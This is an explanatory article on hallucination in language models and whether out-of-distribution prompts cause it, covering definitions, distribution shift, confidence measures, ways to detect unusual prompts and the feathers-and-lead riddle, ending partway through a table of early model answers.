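# Out-of-distribution prompts and hallucination in language models

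## How language models answer, and what hallucination and distribution shift mean

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, is a computer program that continues text. A user types a question or an instruction, called the prompt, and the program answers by producing a continuation. The answers are often right, but sometimes a model produces a falsehood in the same fluent, confident prose as everything else it writes. Researchers call this hallucination. A common explanation is that the prompt differed too much from the text on which developers trained the model. Testing that explanation requires clear definitions, because researchers use "hallucination" in several incompatible senses and measure a model's confidence in more than one way.

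### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For instance, a model can receive the word DEEPSEEK as the four fragments D, EEP, SEE and K. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability is on "Paris". The surrounding software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

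The model learns these probabilities in training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large collection of text to produce a base model. At each position in the text, the training algorithm calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text supplies only positive examples of fluent language.

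In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it behaves more like an assistant and less like an autocomplete. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers often also aim to reduce the number of false statements the model makes.

Neither stage gives the model a way to produce nothing. The probabilities over the next token always sum to one, so the model outputs a token whatever the prompt is, and then another. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the model tends to produce it only if training has made it more probable than a specific guess.

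Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstains (declines to answer). A circuit that is active by default leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates a feature that suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the feature can still suppress the circuit, and the model then makes up an answer. This evidence comes from a single model, and Anthropic's researchers note that their method captures only a fraction of the computation. But it fits the general picture, in which a language model would always answer if developers did not add abstention.

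### What counts as a hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper that OpenAI's post summarises, uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Its opening example is a request for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the model knows it. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

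"Plausible" excludes misspellings and gibberish but does not by itself require confidence. For example, the false answer "possibly 3 July" is plausible but expresses doubt. OpenAI's post, however, also describes hallucination as a model confidently generating an untrue answer. A confident error is a wrong answer that expresses no doubt or has a high measured or stated probability of being right. Confident errors are more troublesome because the reader gets no warning.

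Intrinsic hallucinations are falsehoods that contradict the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the question has only one. Extrinsic hallucinations, such as a wrong birthday, contradict the training data or the outside world, so a reader cannot catch them by rereading the prompt.

An answer can agree with a model's training data and still be wrong about the world, however. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, counts such an answer as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. Suppose that late in 2024 someone asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model's training data end in September 2023. The model answers Tokyo, 2021, which agrees with its training data but is wrong because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. A description of Storyhouse,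 a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, does count as a hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it. The reason for the distinction is partly practical, since training a model to abstain would prevent the invented description but would not teach the model about the Paris Games.

The meaning of "hallucination" changed as the term moved between fields. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one, and it later came to cover fluent errors about the world in general. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone using the word first specify a reference world (such as a document or the current state of a web page), which part of it the model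 can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Under their formal definition, an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world.

Trick questions don't fit these definitions neatly. If a model answers that a pound of lead outweighs a pound of feathers, the statement is plausible and false, so it counts as a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' definition. But the same model may correctly explain what a pound is, in which case the error seems to come from how it handled the question rather than from a missing fact.

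In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between such cases. They study what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw of tokens. In their example, a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. They treat systematic failures of reasoning as a different mechanism, and think it unhelpful to put both under one name. Liu and colleagues likewise reserve the word "hallucination" for incorrect beliefs about the reference world, and list distribution shift among the other sources of error. Their formal definition does not quite fit this distinction, since it depends only on the claims in the output, and a false claim such as "lead is heavier" would count as a hallucination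 whatever caused it.

Other writers define hallucination much more broadly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "reasoning hallucination" for output that looks logically sound but misapplies logic, which would include a failed answer to a riddle. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of eight model configurations on 2,925 questions. In one setting, hallucination rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors persisted even when the model gave the relevant facts correctly in isolation.

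A broad definition of hallucination, as any plausible false statement, seems safer for studying its causes. Excluding failures of reasoning by definition would rule out a possible cause before considering the evidence.

### Distribution shift

A distribution here is a set of relative frequencies. The training distribution is how often each kind of text and task occurs in the data a model learned from. The prompt distribution is how often each kind of prompt reaches the model, whether in training, in a test or in everyday use. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training distribution and the distribution it faces. An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt differs substantially from the training data, whether in its wording, topic or format, or in the fact or rule needed to answer it correctly.

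The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses two quantities: P(*x*), how often each input *x* occurs, and P(*y* | *x*), how probable it is that *y* is the right answer given *x*. If both are the same in training and in use, there is no shift.

Covariate shift changes P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*). People ask different questions, but the right answer to each question stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the details that identified cats in photographs, such as the texture of fur, may be missing.

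Concept shift changes P(*y* | *x*), so the same input now has a different right answer. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across regions of the United States. A translation system that learned one region's usage would make mistakes in another, even on identical sentences. The Olympics question is also an example of concept shift, because its right answer changed over time from Tokyo to Paris.

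Under covariate shift, a good enough model could be right everywhere, because the same rule covers the old and new inputs. Learning the old rule more thoroughly does not help under concept shift, because the rule itself changes. In the textbook's extreme example, every "cat" is relabeled "dog" while the pictures stay the same, so the change could not be detected from the inputs.

In practice, covariate shift and concept shift can be hard to tell apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap, because one can compare the old and new answers to *x* only if *x* occurs in both sets. A prompt that never occurred in training may count as a new case of an old rule or as a case of a new rule, depending on how one describes it.

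### Confidence and calibration

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts methods for measuring a language model's confidence into probability-based, verbalised and consistency-based approaches.

A language model computes a probability for each token in its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, while taking a form of average avoids penalizing long answers. Either score reflects how probable that exact string was, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them.

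Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "90%", when a user asks how sure it is. It is easy to get and requires no access to the model's internals, but the model generates it by the same process as the answer.

Measuring agreement among a model's answers requires running the same prompt several times. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group together answers that imply each other, and compute the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the meanings vary more. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, this entropy scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed on the raw wording scored 0.691.

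A model's stated confidence and its answer probability can diverge, sometimes badly. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (about −0.005) between the averages of the two measures in models post-trained to follow instructions. Both measures were often near their maximum, which left little variation to correlate. Kumaran found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

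Studies disagree about which measure of a model's confidence is best. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement among samples was the most informative single signal, but it took about ten times as much computation as stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got the opposite ranking on 100 trivia questions with two model families. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 on the same kind of scale, while agreement with three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. Their sample is small, with 17 errors in all, but in six of those errors the repeated answers all agreed with the wrong answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain by this measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that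 the best measure can also change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical. A report that a model "was confident" is therefore incomplete unless it says how confidence was measured.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and so on for every other figure. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful, since a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A calibrated model also still makes mistakes, including on a fifth of the answers it holds with 80% confidence.

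Base models are often well calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining and matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. But calibration is measured on a particular set of questions, and a model that is well calibrated on one prompt distribution may not be on another.

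Kalai and colleagues write that errors in language models "often stem from out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts", meaning prompts unlike the training data, and they offer the feathers-and-lead question as one that may be unlikely in that data. The claim appears in a short paragraph in a list of additional factors, and they give no experiment or count to support "often". Their main results assume that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use, and still derive errors. For the miscounted Ds, they say shift could play a part but suspect the model more, because DeepSeek-R1, a model that spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts correctly. Whether language models' errors often stem from OOD prompts therefore remains to be tested.

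## What makes a prompt out-of-distribution

To find out whether OOD prompts cause errors, researchers need a way to tell which prompts are OOD. Distribution shift is defined as a difference between two whole sets of frequencies, so the definition cannot classify a single prompt. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as how probable the prompt is, how often its phrases occur in the training text, or whether it requires an unfamiliar rule. These tests often give different results for the same prompt, so whether a claim about OOD prompts is true can depend on the test used.

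### Low probability

Under the simplest test, a prompt is OOD if a model fitted to the training text gives it a low probability.

The product of the token probabilities is not much use by itself because it falls as the prompt gets longer. If each token of an ordinary 50-token prompt has a probability of 0.2, the whole prompt has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length. A harder problem is that a model can assign higher probability to data from a different distribution than to the data it learned from.

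*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) shows this problem in image models. Models trained on photographs of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses assigned a higher likelihood (for images, a probability density) to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on. The same thing happened with several other pairs of image collections. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that it happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

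A prompt can be out-of-distribution even when a model assigns it a high probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and ten tails. But 100 tosses come out all heads only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are so many sequences with about ten tails. Someone who saw 100 heads should suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable under the 90% model. A comparable prompt might repeat one common word hundreds of times. Each repetition is easy to predict, but hardly any training text looks like that.

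According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the failure also affects autoregressive models, which produce their output piece by piece, as language models do. This is a good reason to distrust the test for text, but the autoregressive model in the 2018 experiments predicts pixels, so the result does not measure how often the test fails on text.

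A prompt's probability can be a misleading measure of whether it is out-of-distribution. A rare surname makes a question less probable even if the model can answer it correctly, but changing one word of a famous puzzle leaves nearly every token as predictable as before.

### Few matches in the training text

A second test is to search the training text for the prompt. The crudest version counts a prompt as OOD if it never occurs there word for word. This requirement is far too weak because nearly every long prompt meets it, including those that models routinely answer correctly. Suppose that only ten tokens are plausible at each position in a 20-token prompt. That allows 10²⁰ different prompts. A training corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ strings of that length, so it could hold no more than one in ten million of them.

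*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that having seen the exact questions before can make no measurable difference to a model's score. The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, to train two copies of a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One copy practised on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and the other practised directly on the test problems. The first copy scored 74.04% on the test and the second 74.00%, compared with 68.80% for the original model.

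The result depends on the training method, though. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce written solutions, the copy trained on the test problems scored 64.20% and the copy trained on the training problems scored 42.00%. Both scored below the original model, so this training evidently did some harm, but having trained on the exact test problems made a large difference.

Searching for parts of the prompt, such as a name, a phrase, or a name close to a date, is more useful. This is possible for some open models, such as OLMo, whose training text the Allen Institute for AI publishes. Search tools such as infini-gram can count how often a string occurs in a corpus of that size. A count of zero for "Kalai's birthday is" would not show that the date is missing, since an article might say "born in" or give the date in another language. Nor does a high count show that the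 training text contains the right answer. The sentences of a famous riddle may occur thousands of times, always followed by the original answer, which is wrong for an altered version.

### Distance inside the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. A prompt could count as out-of-distribution if these numbers lie far from those that the training text produces. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the training average, scaled by how much the training examples vary in each direction.

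Such a measure is hard to check on a model trained on much of the web, because almost any kind of text might have been in its training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch, with 25 million parameters, on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They assumed, but did not check, that GPT-4's stories contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot split a word into unfamiliar fragments.

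They then put typos into a chosen share of the words, at most one per word. A typo could be a swap of two neighbouring letters, a letter from an adjacent key or a wrong capital. To measure the effect inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. The number of different features in use rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

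Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of unfamiliarity into what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

In this formula, x is the list of internal numbers and Dz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training text. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active. A feature active in half the examples has a weight of log(1) = 0 and adds nothing to the score. A feature active in 1% of them has a weight of log(99), or about 4.6, so rare features raise the score quickly.

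The average score, which was higher for text further from the training text, was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for stories with typos in half their words. Style also affected the score, which was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. By this measure, prompts were OOD to different degrees, and Shakespeare was further from the training text than the misspelled stories.

Whether a slightly odd text counts as OOD depends heavily on the measure used. When 80% of words had typos, the energy score separated misspelled from clean text almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.982, and entropy, which reflects how unsure the model is of its predictions, scored 0.784. When 20% of words had typos, the three scores fell to 0.815, 0.762 and 0.573, and no correlation between the measures exceeded 0.09 in size. The classification also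 depends on the cut-off. In the test with 80% typos, a cut-off one standard deviation above the clean average wrongly flagged about 15% of clean texts, while a cut-off at three standard deviations missed about 11% of the misspelled ones.

There is some independent evidence that the energy score measures something real. Suresh and colleagues further trained the small model on misspelled stories, using a different tenth of the stories each time. Training on the tenth with the highest energy scores led to an average penalty about 3% lower than training on the tenth with the lowest. Choosing stories by entropy instead made almost no difference. However, the autoencoder was also trained only on clean stories, so part of the rise in features may come from its own lack of training on typos rather than the model's.

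To measure false answers, which the TinyStories experiment does not do, Suresh and colleagues tested larger models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo.

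Typos are less clearly OOD for these models, because web text is full of them. Suresh and colleagues think this is probably why the energy scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more in Llama than in the small model. When they repeated the test on a set of questions designed to exclude any that might have leaked into training data, Llama's score fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of the words. Some of the larger drop on the original questions may have occurred because typos made it harder for Llama to recall questions it had memorised.

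### A changed rule or goal

The tests so far measure properties of the prompt but not of the correct answer. A prompt made entirely of ordinary words can still require an unusual answer. For example, "copy this sentence, including its spelling mistakes" uses common words but requires keeping mistakes that would usually be corrected.

Researchers can easily control this kind of novelty by changing the rules of arithmetic. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took simple sums from a popular set of school mathematics problems and applied one of nine changes. If "+" means multiplication, 123 + 10 is 1,230. If every result is increased by five, the answer is 138. Other changes reverse the digits of each number, negate the result or write it in a different base. They chose a well-known source so that a model that recalled the usual result would generally be wrong.

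The instructions always stated that notation had changed. Some also stated the new rule, and some gave worked examples. The percentages of correct answers for four of the models were as follows.

| Model | No rule, no examples | 512 examples only | Rule stated, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
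| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

The scores in the first column are what we would expect if the models just did ordinary arithmetic, because the ordinary answer happens to be right about 20% of the time. The models were given no rule or examples there, so they couldn't have known the new rule, and their low scores are little evidence about their reasoning. In the other columns, stating the rule helped most models more than 512 examples did, although GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples.

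O'Brien and colleagues also classified the errors of Qwen2.5 72B. As the model saw more examples, it gave the ordinary answer less often and more often tried the new rule but failed. For swapped or reversed digits, it still often reverted to ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

Chen and colleagues report a similar drop when they replaced a rule in competition problems with a false one and told the model to use it. A seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on changed ones. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, but the model kept to the usual order. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar rules making the problems harder, rather than from the model reverting to the old ones. Testing people on the same problems would help separate these two causes, but O'Brien and colleagues say they did not attempt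 a human comparison, partly because of the cost.

Whether a prompt that states a new arithmetic rule is an example of concept shift or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only "123 + 10", this is concept shift, because the same sum now has a different right answer. If the input is the whole prompt, including the sentence that states the new rule, the link between prompt and answer has not changed, because following an explicit instruction was always right. The shift is then a covariate shift towards a rare kind of instruction. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a study has to choose one before it can say what kind of shift it measured.

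### A changed format or mode of interaction

The same question can also be asked in a different form, such as a chat message, a spoken request or the fiftieth turn of a long conversation. Pretraining text consists largely of documents, whereas users mostly hold dialogues with a model. Post-training reduces this mismatch. Kalai and colleagues assume a single prompt distribution, but they call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails.

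Speech transcripts are a natural example of a changed format. Suresh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on a reading test and on a version whose passages were speech-recognition transcripts containing errors. The model's answers exactly matched the reference answers 59.97% of the time on clean passages and 49.45% of the time on transcripts. Training the model to represent the transcripts more like the clean passages raised the score on transcripts to 58.33%. But it also raised the score on clean passages to 67.88%, so the gap only shrank from 10.5 to 9.6 points. The training seems to have improved the model's general ability at the task more than it reduced the effect of the format.

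Small changes to the instructions can also affect accuracy, depending on the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried four wordings of the instructions for changed-rule arithmetic. With eight examples in the prompt, accuracy varied across the wordings with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 0.4 points for GPT-5. But two of the wordings asked for an answer without any working, so the test didn't isolate the effect of format. Seeing that a prompt's format has changed also isn't enough to tell whether the model has learned to ignore that change.

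### Seven prompts compared

The table applies the five tests to seven prompts. The entries are judgments about a typical model that learned from web text, not measurements.

| Prompt | Low probability | Few matches | Distant inside the model | Changed rule or goal | Changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | No | No | No | No | No |
| A famous riddle in its usual wording | No | No | No | No | No |
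| The same riddle with one detail changed | No | Only the changed part | Probably not | Yes, relative to the usual answer | No |
| The birthday of an obscure person | Only the name | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| An event after the training cut-off | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Only if an older answer was once right | No |
| Misspelled text | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a degree | No | No |
| Arithmetic with a changed rule | Only the stated rule | Only the stated rule | Unclear | Yes | No |

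The tests all give the same result only for the prompts in the first two rows. Typos make the misspelled text look strange but don't change its meaning, so the right answer stays the same. The altered riddle has a new answer but looks familiar, so a measure of how unusual the wording is would probably not flag it, even though models often give the old answer.

Kalai and colleagues point out that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it occurs many times in the training text, while an obscure person's birthday may occur only once, perhaps in an obituary. In their analysis, both questions come from the same prompt distribution. The question about the obscure birthday is OOD in the sense that the training text may not contain the answer, but there need not be any distribution shift, since some facts are as rare in use as they are in training. Counting every missing fact as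 a shift would attribute many errors to shift only because of that definition.

When a question concerns an event after the training cut-off, the training text may contain no answer or an outdated one. "Who won the 2030 World Cup?" asks for a fact that no current model's training text can contain. A question about the latest Summer Olympics has an outdated answer in the training text, so the model may have learned a specific wrong answer.

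None of the seven prompts has a changed format, but any of them could. For example, if the question about France were given to the model as a garbled transcript, its format would be OOD, but the fact needed to answer it would be just as familiar.

### Letter counting

The question "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" is harder to classify. The rule for counting letters has not changed, and questions of the form "how many … are in …" are common, but this exact question was probably rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong and that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7.

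They suspect a poor model more than distribution shift. They call a model poor if no setting of its parameters could represent the right rule well, or if such a setting exists but training did not find it. Either problem can occur without a shift.

Their example of the first kind is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it must give each ending the same probability in both. If it answers "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, its error rate is 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second. When the two sentences are equally common, its average error rate is (1 − q + q)/2 = 1/2 for any q. The model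 is wrong half the time even on the prompts it trained on, and more training data would not help.

Letter counting is a less extreme version of the same problem. The model receives DEEPSEEK in four fragments, so it cannot read the letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, gets around this by spelling the word out first. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for the task than V3, assuming the two had similar training data.

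This is plausible, but the two models' training also differs in a way that may affect the comparison, since R1's post-training led it to write out long reasoning before answering. Spelling the word out may also replace an unusual question with a series of more familiar ones, such as whether E is a D. In that case, R1 would succeed partly by reducing the distribution shift. Reasoning also doesn't remove every effect of unusual text, since GPT-5-thinking-nano still does worse on text with typos. An improvement with reasoning is therefore weak evidence about the cause of an error.

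A better experiment would test one model on common and rare words from the training text that have the same length and split into tokens in a similar way. If the model miscounted letters just as often in the common words, unfamiliarity with the word would not be the cause. If it miscounted mainly in the rare ones, distribution shift would look more important than Kalai and colleagues suspect.

### The charge of circularity

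There are many tests for whether a prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD), so when a model answers a prompt incorrectly, it is easy to find a test by which that prompt counts as OOD. A critic could fairly object that people call a prompt OOD *because* the model got it wrong. The claim that OOD prompts cause errors would then be true by definition and would not explain why the errors happen.

Researchers can avoid this by deciding which prompts are OOD before looking at the answers. Suresh and colleagues controlled the training text and set the share of typos themselves, while O'Brien and colleagues changed the rule of arithmetic. In both cases the label depends on how the researchers built the prompt, so it would stay the same even if the model answered everything correctly. GPT-5 answered 83.7% of the changed-rule questions correctly without any examples, which shows that a model can answer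 OOD prompts correctly. Models can also err on prompts that aren't OOD, as the trigram model does.

Another option is to measure a prompt's distance from a fixed set of training examples. Chen and colleagues took 44,785 problems and used a sentence encoder, a separate language program, to place problems with similar content near each other. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, then tested them on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances. Training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score by 7.25 percentage points on the nearest group and by 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points on the next three, but lowered it by 2.5 points on the furthest. A three-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the nearest group to a loss of 3.75 on the furthest.

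The gains shrink steadily with distance in both models, as one would expect if shift matters. The losses at the greatest distance are less certain, since 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems. Chen and colleagues also measured distance only from the 2,000 problems used in the extra training, not from the much larger pretraining text, and they acknowledge that a different encoder might have grouped the problems differently.

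Corpus search comes closest to directly testing whether a prompt is OOD, because it examines the pretraining text itself. For the result to count as evidence, researchers have to decide in advance which phrases to look for, how to treat paraphrases and how few matches make a prompt OOD. Otherwise they could keep narrowing the search after each model error until it found no matches. The search also has to cover the post-training data, which may contain many examples of a question that is rare on the web. There is no standard procedure for this, and Tamang and colleagues say that best practices for detecting shift in high-dimensional data, which would include text, are not yet settled.

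Outsiders cannot run such a search for most widely used models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, and DeepSeek has released its models' parameters but not their training data. Claims about what is rare in that data, including Kalai and colleagues' suggestion about the feathers-and-lead question, are mostly guesses.

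## The feathers and lead question

"Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" is an old riddle. Both weigh a pound, but people often pick the lead because it is denser. Kalai and colleagues use the riddle to illustrate how an OOD prompt could cause an error. The example is hard to interpret because the riddle is famous and models can get it wrong in two opposite ways.

### The claim in the 2025 paper

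Kalai and colleagues discuss distribution shift in four sentences. They note that programs that sort things into categories are often tested on data that differs from their training data, and argue by analogy that errors in language models often have the same cause. The two works they cite on shift date from 2009 and 2012, before large language models existed. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which they say "may be unlikely in the training data" and "may induce erroneous answers in certain models".

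Kalai and colleagues hedge both statements, and they do not name a model that fails, quote a wrong answer or count how often the question occurs in any training text. It is easy to confirm that some models have failed on questions like this one, but much less clear whether the question is rare and whether its rarity causes the errors.

### How common the riddle is

In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) used Google searches to estimate how often ChatGPT might have seen different versions of the riddle in training. His searches returned the following numbers of results.

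| Wording | Results |
|---|---|
| A pound of lead or a pound of feathers | 4,750 |
| A pound of feathers or a pound of lead | 1,240 |
| A kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of lead | 7 |
| A kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead | 1 |

These figures are rough because Google's result counts are estimates, and they describe the web on the day of the search rather than ChatGPT's training text. Roitblat's searches began "Which weighs more", so they missed pages with the wording "What's heavier", which Kalai and colleagues use. But the differences are large enough that the ordering is probably right. The two pound-for-pound wordings had about 850 times as many results as the kilogram-for-kilogram one.

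Whether a question that appears on about 6,000 pages is "unlikely" depends on what it is compared with. If each page contained the riddle once, at 15 tokens, the riddle would make up less than one hundred-millionth of a ten-trillion-token training corpus. Nearly every specific question is unlikely in that sense, but the riddle is far more common than a birthday that occurs in one obituary.

On a more charitable reading of the claim, the riddle could be unusual among weight comparisons even though its wording is well known. In everyday text, someone who asks which of two things is heavier usually expects one of them to be heavier, whereas in the riddle neither is. However, pages that print the riddle presumably tend to print its answer too, so a model trained on them would have seen this exception many times.

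### Two opposite errors

A model can wrongly answer "the lead is heavier" to the original riddle, or "they weigh the same" to a changed version where the weights differ. Familiarity with the riddle should make the first error less likely, because the model has seen the right answer. But it could make the second more likely, because the model has learned an answer that no longer applies.

Changing one unit makes the weights differ. A kilogram of feathers weighs about 2.2 times as much as a pound of lead (1,000 grams against 454).

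Gold is a subtler case, because dealers traditionally weigh precious metals in troy units. A troy pound is 12 troy ounces of 31.1 grams each, or 373 grams, so a troy pound of gold is about 80 grams lighter than an ordinary pound of feathers. But a troy ounce of gold is heavier than an ordinary ounce of feathers, which is 28.3 grams.

*Evaluation of Medium-Large Language Models at Zero-Shot Closed Book Generative Question Answering* (Peinl and Wirth, 2023) includes the trick question "Which weighs more, a pound of silver or a pound of gold?" in a test set for language models. The troy pound makes no difference to the answer, because it applies to both metals. If feathers replaced the silver, "they weigh the same" would be right or wrong depending on which pound was used for the gold. A fair test would have to specify the pound, although "the gold is heavier" would be wrong either way.

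The next table compares the correct answers with those a model would give if it always chose the denser material or always repeated the answer to the original riddle.

| Question | Right answer | Denser material | Riddle's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pound of feathers or a pound of lead | Equal | Lead | Equal |
| A pound of feathers or a kilogram of lead | Lead | Lead | Equal |
| A kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead | Feathers | Lead | Equal |
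| An ordinary pound of feathers or a troy pound of gold | Feathers | Gold | Equal |

A model can answer the original riddle correctly by repeating a memorised "equal", without comparing the weights. The version with a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead is more informative, because comparing the weights gives "feathers", choosing the denser material gives "lead", and repeating the riddle's answer gives "equal".

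### Tests on early models

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, asked language models 36 questions about everyday physics, five of them about weights. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Aleph Alpha's Luminous, and later added GPT-4. One question was whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. They report that every model except GPT-4 chose the metal.

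The published answers don't quite match that description. An earlier version of the study, *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), prints the three older models' replies, shortened where a model began to repeat itself. Only GPT-3 chose the metal as heavier, while Luminous and OPT chose the feathers.

| Question | Right answer | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of metal or of feathers | Metal | Metal | Metal | Feathers |
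| A kilogram of metal or of feathers | Equal | Metal | Feathers | Feathers |
| A kilogram of metal or of rock | Equal | Metal | No choice | Metal |
| A kilogram of metal or of lead | Equal | Lead | No choice | Metal |
| A kilogram of metal or of feathers, with a hint | Equal | Equal | Feathers | Feathers |

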